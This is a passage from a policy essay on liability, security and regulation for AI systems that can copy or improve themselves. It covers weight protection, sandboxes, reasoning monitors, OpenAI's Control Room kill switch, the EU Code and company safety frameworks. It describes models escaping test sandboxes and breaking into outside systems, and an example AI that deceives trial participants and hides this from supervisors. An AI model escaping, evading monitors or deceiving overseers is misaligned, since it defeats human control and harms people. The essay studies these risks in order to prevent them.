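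The model doesn't account for the limited supply of machines. If only 5,000 suitable computers existed, there could never be 8,100 copies on separate machines, and growth would slow well before the limit as unprotected machines became harder to find. The rates would also change. Defenders might find a weakness that every copy shares and remove most of them in a day, or the copies might learn to hide. The number of copies also doesn't measure the harm, since a thousand copies sending spam may do less damage than one inside a hospital.

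The third premise requires only that such harm may happen, which the replication tests support. They don't measure d, because none of them included people trying to remove the copies, so we don't know which column of the table is more accurate.

### The time left to correct a self-improving system

An AI that improves itself inside a company has a known owner that can switch it off. Victims would know whom to sue, although the company might be unable to pay. The distinctive danger is that the company may have too little time to notice and correct an error before the faulty model helps build its successor.

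Suppose a developer needs five months to find a subtle fault, trace it to a training exercise and retrain the system. In the earlier model with r at 1.5, the first doubling of capability took 12 months, which would leave seven months after the repair. The fourth took 4.2 months, so a system twice as capable would arrive before the developer finished the repair. The new system might have inherited the fault and be better at hiding it.

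Liability does little before a model is released. A fault would be easiest to fix at that stage, but nobody outside the company has been harmed yet, so nobody has a reason to sue. Shavell points out that liability makes use of what victims know, and that regulation may have the advantage when the state has to make an effort to discover a danger.

Courts would also be slow to establish the rules. Law professor Gabriel Weil considers a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI capability, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer paper. In that case, the first lawsuits would not finish in time to teach companies that they had to pay. Weil proposes that legislatures announce the rules in advance, which would solve the problem of slow precedents but would not give an engineer more time to find the fault.

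The argument is weaker for self-improvement than for copying. Faster development doesn't matter if the search for faults speeds up equally, and AI can help with that search. A developer that has kept the older weights can also go back to them. The best public estimates don't show a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more people and chips. The third premise is therefore more speculative here, though waiting for firm evidence would use up some of the time the developer needs.

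### Making firms pay for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability can deter even a disaster that no company could pay for. It proposes charging a company for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals that risk. This challenges the second premise, because the company would pay in advance for a disaster that might never happen.

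His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1,000 billion = $2 billion

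Weil would add this sum as punitive damages, so each participant would receive another $20 million. A company that expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as the risk to the volunteers.

How well this works depends on how often small accidents happen. The developer worth $50 billion created an expected loss of $10 billion, so a jury following Weil's method would award $10 billion after a near miss. Suppose the $2 billion precaution would prevent near misses too. The developer will buy it only if

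0.5 + 10n > 2

where n is the chance of a near miss and the other figures are in billions of dollars. So n has to be above 15%. A court could multiply the award to make up for rarer near misses, as Shavell suggests for harms that are hard to trace, but it could not collect more than the $50 billion the developer has. Even with awards that large, near misses would need a chance of more than 3%.

Weil accepts that his proposal fails if companies expect few such warnings. He also recognises that a company might prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore limit punitive damages to cases where the best precautions against the small accident would also make a catastrophe less likely.

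Copying may produce the warnings his method needs. In the growth model, 40% of outbreaks that start with one copy die out on their own, and each would be a near miss if somebody noticed it and could identify the company responsible. But a self-improving system might give no warning outside the company until it was dangerous.

American law would have to change first. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation. Someone also has to sue. Hugging Face decided not to, though the prospect of billions of dollars might change a victim's mind.

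The most obvious objection is that no jury can tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.02% chance, even though the lower figure would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar guess before anything has gone wrong. That is a good reply when a precaution is expensive, but a cheap one would be worth requiring at either probability, so the regulator wouldn't need a precise figure.

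### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous abilities. A company that could neither afford a policy nor find enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its system. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still advocating this in February 2026, along with strict liability and punitive damages.

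Few companies would buy that much insurance voluntarily. The developer worth $50 billion would pay about $10 billion to insure against a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, and 95% of that premium would cover losses it could not pay itself. If the law required the policy and the insurer could check the precaution, the developer would spend $2 billion on safety to avoid the $10 billion premium.

No insurer could cover $1 trillion. Suppose the developer could buy at most $100 billion of cover. With its own $50 billion, it would face 1% of $150 billion, or $1.5 billion, and would still refuse to pay for the precaution.

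Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company gains little by training them properly. An AI insurer could check whether a test network was connected to the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had trained its model carefully. Shavell adds that compulsory insurance would exclude some people who can't afford the premium but would have done more good than harm.

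A rule that forbids deployment until an insurer agrees to cover the system is a safeguard applied in advance, as Weil more or less admits when he calls it a hybrid. He disagrees with supporters of regulation mainly about who should approve the system. He prefers an insurer because it loses money if it is wrong, and because he thinks government agencies are poorly placed to understand the most advanced AI.

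Weil also argues that nobody can write rules that would make an AI safe however capable it is, short of banning development past some point. This is an objection to the fourth premise, that safeguards would prevent enough harm. But rules about where a system can run don't depend on knowing how to make the model itself safe. Weil also thinks direct rules for open models may be needed, along with government help against hackers working for other states.

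### Whether ordinary cyber defence is enough

Companies and internet providers already fight worms by fixing weaknesses, disconnecting infected machines and restoring files from backups. One could argue that they will deal with AI worms the same way. This challenges the third premise, because somebody could then stop the harm.

This objection is serious because, in the growth model, defenders don't have to catch every copy. In the table, cutting the average life of a copy from five days to 40 hours makes the number of copies shrink instead of grow. Fixing weaknesses also helps by lowering b.

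Past cleanups are only moderately encouraging. The internet providers that removed 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days did so at a rate of about 0.18 a day, assuming a steady pace. That would not be enough against copies that multiplied at 0.5 a day. But the effective rate was probably higher, because a disconnected device can't infect others while its owner cleans it.

Incentives are a bigger problem. The owner of a cheap TV box may not notice that it is attacking somebody else's website, and has little reason to pay for a repair. A bank looks after its computers much better. Ordinary defences will probably protect well-run organisations from early AI worms but leave many neglected devices exposed.

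Much ordinary cyber defence has to be in place before an attack. If it works, safeguards should still come first, but computer owners would bear more of the burden and AI developers less. Cyber defence does not address faults that developers fail to notice in their own self-improving systems.

### What strict control would cost

Strict control could slow useful research and protect large companies from competition. Outside researchers learned much of what we know about self-replication by running open-weight models on their own machines. If only a few companies could hold such models, there would be fewer independent tests of what the models can do. Fixed security costs would also burden small companies more than large ones. A security programme costing $20 million a year is 0.04% of the value of a $50 billion developer but 40% of the value of a $50 million start-up.

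These costs count against the fourth premise, and a broad rule would make them large. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that agents are similar enough to traditional products that tort law needs only targeted changes. He also notes that some of AI's benefits go to people other than the firms that pay for it. Making those firms bear every cost could therefore discourage useful work. Weil would subsidise the useful work directly, because excusing a company from liability rewards dangerous projects along with beneficial ones.

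Herbosch limits his analysis to existing and foreseeable systems. For most of these, including the dentist's agent, his conclusion is compatible with the argument for prior control, which concerns only systems that can spread or rapidly improve. A rule limited to such systems would not cover the travel agency's software. The objection about open research remains strong even under that rule, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a regulator would have to decide before outsiders had studied it.

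Regulators are also likely to set some standards wrongly. In Shavell's 1983 model, an official who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. That standard would require too much of a university team running a small model on a disconnected computer and too little of a developer with thousands of connected GPUs. If firms are also liable for harm, the official can usually set a lower standard, because the riskier firms have a financial reason to do more than it requires. Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

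The exception is a firm that could cause far more harm than its assets could cover. If the law already required the $2 billion precaution, liability would add little. It would add much more in cases like the break-ins of 2026, where the companies could probably have paid for the damage and no regulator could have listed every check a careful tester should make.

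## What strict security control consists of and who is bound to it

Advance safeguards are worth requiring only if they prevent enough harm to justify their cost. For AI that could copy or improve itself, these safeguards include protecting the weights, isolating tests, limiting permissions, monitoring the AI, shutting it down, requiring checks by companies that rent out computers, and reporting incidents. Most of this work falls to the developer. The largest developers have greatly tightened their security since the intrusions of July 2026, but few laws mention self-replication, and these developers have given it less weight in their own policies since 2024.

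### Protecting the weights

Blocking access to a model's weights prevents the model from copying them and thieves from running it elsewhere. The developer and any cloud company that stores the weights have to protect them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out how to do this in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways of attacking the weights and defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last.

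| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard, describes it as a level that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. The standard also has to let researchers use the weights, which they need every day for their work. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said some weights were still stored on researchers' own laptops.

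Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, runs Irregular, the company whose misconfigured tests let several developers' models onto the internet in 2026. This suggests that even people who help write a good standard can find it harder to meet on every machine than to write.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has some of the most specific rules. Under its security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set up alerts for copying to unapproved devices. The chapter lists the model itself as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Security against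 such attackers corresponds to about SL3, so a foreign intelligence service could probably still get in.

The Code also includes limiting how much data can leave through the software that uses the weights. If a data centre lets out at most 5 gigabytes a day, 744 gigabytes of weights would take about 149 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice, but a 4-gigabyte model could leave on the first day.

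Protecting the weights does not protect the knowledge behind them. A later RAND report points out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain. This matters most for self-improvement, because if an AI system discovers a much cheaper way to train models, an engineer who changes jobs could take the idea along without copying any files.

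### Keeping tests off the internet

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have done so from a network with no outside connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI now runs these models in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do. It puts the sandboxes inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape.

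OpenAI calls this "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another should hold. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of three layers misses one escape attempt in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if 2% of attempts exploit a flaw that all three layers share, the proportion is

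0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021

or about one in 48. Adding a fourth similar layer would hardly change this, so developers gain more by building layers that work in different ways.

Both the developer and any contractor that runs its tests must be responsible for isolation, since either can leave a connection open. Isolation does not work for an agent that needs the internet to do its job, such as the travel agency's agent, which could not have collected hotel prices from a sealed network.

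### Permissions, monitoring and approval

The deployer has to decide what an agent already at work can reach. The travel agency could have let its agent read web pages but not log in to anything. Under the EU Code, developers give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and review who has access at least every six months. A deployer could do the same with its agents' passwords and payment limits. But these limits apply only to access the deployer grants. Claude Mythos 5, for example, got into a security company with credentials it had found on somebody else's system.

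Monitoring is meant to catch what the limits miss. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three stages at OpenAI. Small programs called probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, other models check its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can then review the full record and decide whether to alert a person. A smaller developer might struggle to afford the new monitoring, whose computing overhead Constantin (2026) put at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

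OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with the new system in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and in June OpenAI's staff received a warning and let the test continue.

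Much of this monitoring depends on reading the model's written reasoning. The monitor can fairly easily catch a model that writes that it intends to cheat, but catching one that doesn't write this is harder. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. This is a problem for self-improvement, because more capable models will also need closer monitoring.

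Human approval works best when people use it sparingly. A clerk who has to approve 90 payments an hour will miss problems that she would notice if she had only two requests a day. Deployers could reserve approval for actions that are serious or hard to reverse, such as deleting records, changing permissions or installing a model on another machine.

### A shutdown that works

In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

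Two and a half hours is a long time for a system that can copy itself, since Palisade's chain of three copies took only slightly longer.

OpenAI announced a replacement called Control Room on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number from a central service. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the service whether the job may continue. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by setting the service to refuse permission. The model then stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds, a delay that comes from storing recent permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects every request.

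The design doesn't rely on the research job to obey an order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's other programs may keep running, but they get no further output from the model. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of false alerts. The 35 seconds start only once a person or system has decided to intervene. In September most of the delay came after the alert, so OpenAI also has to make clear who can stop a run without asking anyone else.

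Control Room can stop a model only if the model sends it a request for permission, and a copy running from its own weights on someone else's computer would never send one.

### Checks by computing providers

A copy that does not hijack a machine has to rent one, so cloud companies could check who their customers are, how they pay and whether a new account suddenly starts dozens of GPU machines. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that included a duty to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

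Such checks can work without catching every account. The more successful copy in the earlier example saved $12 a day. If the provider closes the copy's account every three days and each new account costs $40, the copy saves $36 and then spends $40, so it loses money and cannot pay for a second copy.

These checks would miss hijacked TV boxes and anyone who owns a few GPUs. They would also give a handful of cloud companies a say in who may do AI research. A provider that refuses a customer should probably have to give a reason and allow an appeal, especially if the two compete in selling AI models.

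### Reporting incidents

Reporting a model's escape can help others prevent another one. The EU Code sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The cybersecurity category expressly includes a model taking its own weights out of secure storage. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

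The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, so a five-day limit would have made no difference in those seven months. Developers should therefore be required to search their logs as well as meet a deadline. The Code does ask them to keep track of information about events that could lead up to an incident.

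A company may fear that victims will use its report against it in court. The Code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little, but a victim's lawyer may still find the facts in the report useful.

### Why public weights defeat most of these measures

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the measures that depend on controlling access to the model stop working. The security levels can no longer keep the weights secret, and the developer cannot limit the permissions of copies on other people's computers, read their reasoning or shut them down.

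The EU Code's rules on registers, encryption and access cover only unreleased weights. The Code defines exfiltration as taking weights "from their secure storage", so an agent that downloads a public model from Hugging Face and starts it on a second machine has not exfiltrated anything under the Code. If the agent broke into the second machine, the developer would probably still have to report a cyberattack, but might never learn of the break-in.

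After a model's release, cloud companies can still check their customers, and computer owners can fix security weaknesses. But the developer has most of its influence before release, when it can choose to keep the weights private and test whether the model can copy itself. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model covered by its rules goes on the market.

Keeping more models private would make open research harder, and the Code offers only a partial substitute. It generally requires developers of the most advanced models to let qualified outside evaluators test them, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks, and developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. These terms would suit an established group such as METR. But the developer would usually choose the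 evaluator, and a doctoral student who wants to try an unusual experiment would probably not get access.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act binds developers that sell in the EU, while the Code is a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

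| Text | Is it binding? | Who enforces it | Does it name self-replication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is; the Code is voluntary | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, in the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The state attorney general | No, but it covers a model that evades control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | No, but it takes a similar approach to California's |
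| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Nobody | Yes, as a possible future risk |

California's law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must cover how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage risks from models they use only inside the company. The second requirement could apply to a self-improving system before anyone outside the company has seen it. But each developer largely decides what its plan says, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

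China's framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and later revised, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources and copy itself. It is guidance, so companies break no law by ignoring it.

The EU Code is the most explicit of the four. It lists self-replication and self-improvement among the ways people could lose control of a model, and loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Developers must also tell the AI Office, in general terms, how they plan to improve a model over the next six months and whether they will use other AI systems to do it. They must update this report at least every six months for their most capable models, and sooner if a model changes materially. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the fourth doubling of capability took 4.2 months, so an official who relied on the six-month updates could miss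 a doubling.

Which models the rules cover is a bigger weakness. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. Suppose somebody trained a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that completed Palisade's chain of copies, on 36 trillion tokens:

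6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

This model would fall below both thresholds. The Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough, but someone would first have to notice its capabilities.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter criticised the EU threshold for the opposite reason. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, and feared that hundreds of models would soon exceed 10²⁵. They suggested updating the threshold and considering other measures besides computing power, such as what a model can do. For replication, testing whether a model can copy itself makes much more sense than measuring computing power. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, because a regulator with too few engineers must take developers' reports largely on trust.

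### How companies downgraded replication

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework allowed OpenAI to develop a model further only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or below. A model that could survive and replicate outside the company with very little human direction would be rated "critical", the next level up, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the risk.

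OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and it now has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a "Research Category", along with long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. The company promised to develop better tests for the Research Categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April revisions were the framework's first since 2023.

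OpenAI's reason was that the research categories could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include whether a risk is plausible and whether the company can measure it. That reasoning was defensible in early 2025, when public tests mostly showed models installing themselves on machines they could already access. It is harder to defend after the 2026 tests, in which models broke into other machines before installing themselves. OpenAI could still argue that severe harm is unproven, because nobody has shown that a population of copies could survive people trying to remove it.

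Other developers made similar changes. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomous replication threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy with a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not automatically require stronger ones. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented machines. The company removed that threshold in the February 2025 version but kept those for AI that speeds up AI research.

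All three companies kept a threshold for something like self-improvement and dropped or weakened the one for copying. Since then, the evidence for copying has become stronger than the evidence that self-improvement can sustain itself. The companies still track hacking ability, which a model may use to copy itself, but the model in Palisade's chain would probably not reach a threshold designed for attacks on well-protected targets. It was a small model and only had to exploit an easy weakness on each machine.

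According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical level for hacking. It should also reconsider how the framework treats replication as part of that rewrite.

### Pauses and safety cases

A company that can't yet make a model safe can pause work on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the growing risks to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra could be critical for hacking. After the September incident, OpenAI paused some training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It resumed frontier training with stronger defences on 23 October, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

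InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. This might mean the company can slow down without an emergency, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay cost Anthropic or what it did with the time.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop despite competition. They don't show that a company would stop for long, or while it was behind its rivals. OpenAI complained that it had hurt its competitive position by pausing without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

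OpenAI now wants developers to justify a training run while it is under way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it wrote that it should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a document already used in aviation and nuclear power that sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence. For a training run, the claim might be that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would include the network's design and the results of attempts to get out. The document would also have to list the assumptions that could turn out to be false.

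OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. But it has started using them, and by November every research job at the company in which agents used a model had to have an approved safety case. OpenAI approves these itself. Its own advisory group may review a decision, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. By contrast, the operator of a nuclear plant has to convince a government regulator, who can refuse permission and doesn't lose money if the plant stays closed.

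Outside evaluators working inside a company can help narrow this gap. METR's study of Anthropic shows the value of such access, but no law required the company to let METR in or allow it to publish its evidence. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, less than a third of the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an appropriate time for testing one model. Evaluators would be far more useful with a guaranteed right to stay, publish and report problems to a regulator.

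### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page agreement on what he calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the agreement, each company should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of its board. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and AI systems that get into other computers unintentionally. The last category would presumably include an agent that broke into a machine to copy itself, though the list does not mention replication.

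The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the same day. A missed date would at least be visible. If a company meets them all, the public will know that it has an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good or what it found.

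The main objection to self-policing is that the company pays the auditor and can replace one that is too critical. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they also face regulators and lawsuits if they approve false accounts. A law could create similar consequences for AI auditors, and the accord leaves open turning its measures into law later.

The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies run two of the largest cloud services, so any scheme for checking who rents powerful computers would need both companies.

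If the government does the checking itself, officials who see a powerful model before anyone else could use it for surveillance or favour one company over another, and a secret process would make either hard to detect. By September, the White House had not published its separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI, which is based on an executive order of 2 June. In a letter of 9 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups objected, with good reason, to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The government could publish the rules and the outcome of each review while keeping dangerous technical details secret.

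### What should trigger stricter control

Nearly all these rules need a threshold at which they begin to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that people broadly agree self-improvement is a serious security risk, but not on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It plans to work out thresholds and procedures with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. The institute expects self-improvement to build up through many small advances rather than one breakthrough. If so, there will be no single day when the need for a pause becomes obvious, and companies should agree on a threshold before they reach it.

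In a proposal OpenAI made around the beginning of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI with the right goals could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand. They do not say who would enforce the limits.

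To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is a sensible way to track one company's progress because it changes smoothly as models improve.

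It works less well between companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a page into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, while another divides it into 150 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole page the same probability (8¹⁰⁰ = 4¹⁵⁰), but their perplexities are 8 and 4. Measuring per character could correct for this, but it would still miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, which Pachocki also concedes. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

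A threshold for replication would be easier to define, because an evaluator can check whether the copy answers requests. The evaluator could give a model a fixed budget and a set of isolated machines with ordinary defences, and count how often the model set up a working copy on one of them. Developers and regulators would still have to agree on how strong those defences should be, and on whether one success in a hundred attempts is enough reason to keep the weights private.
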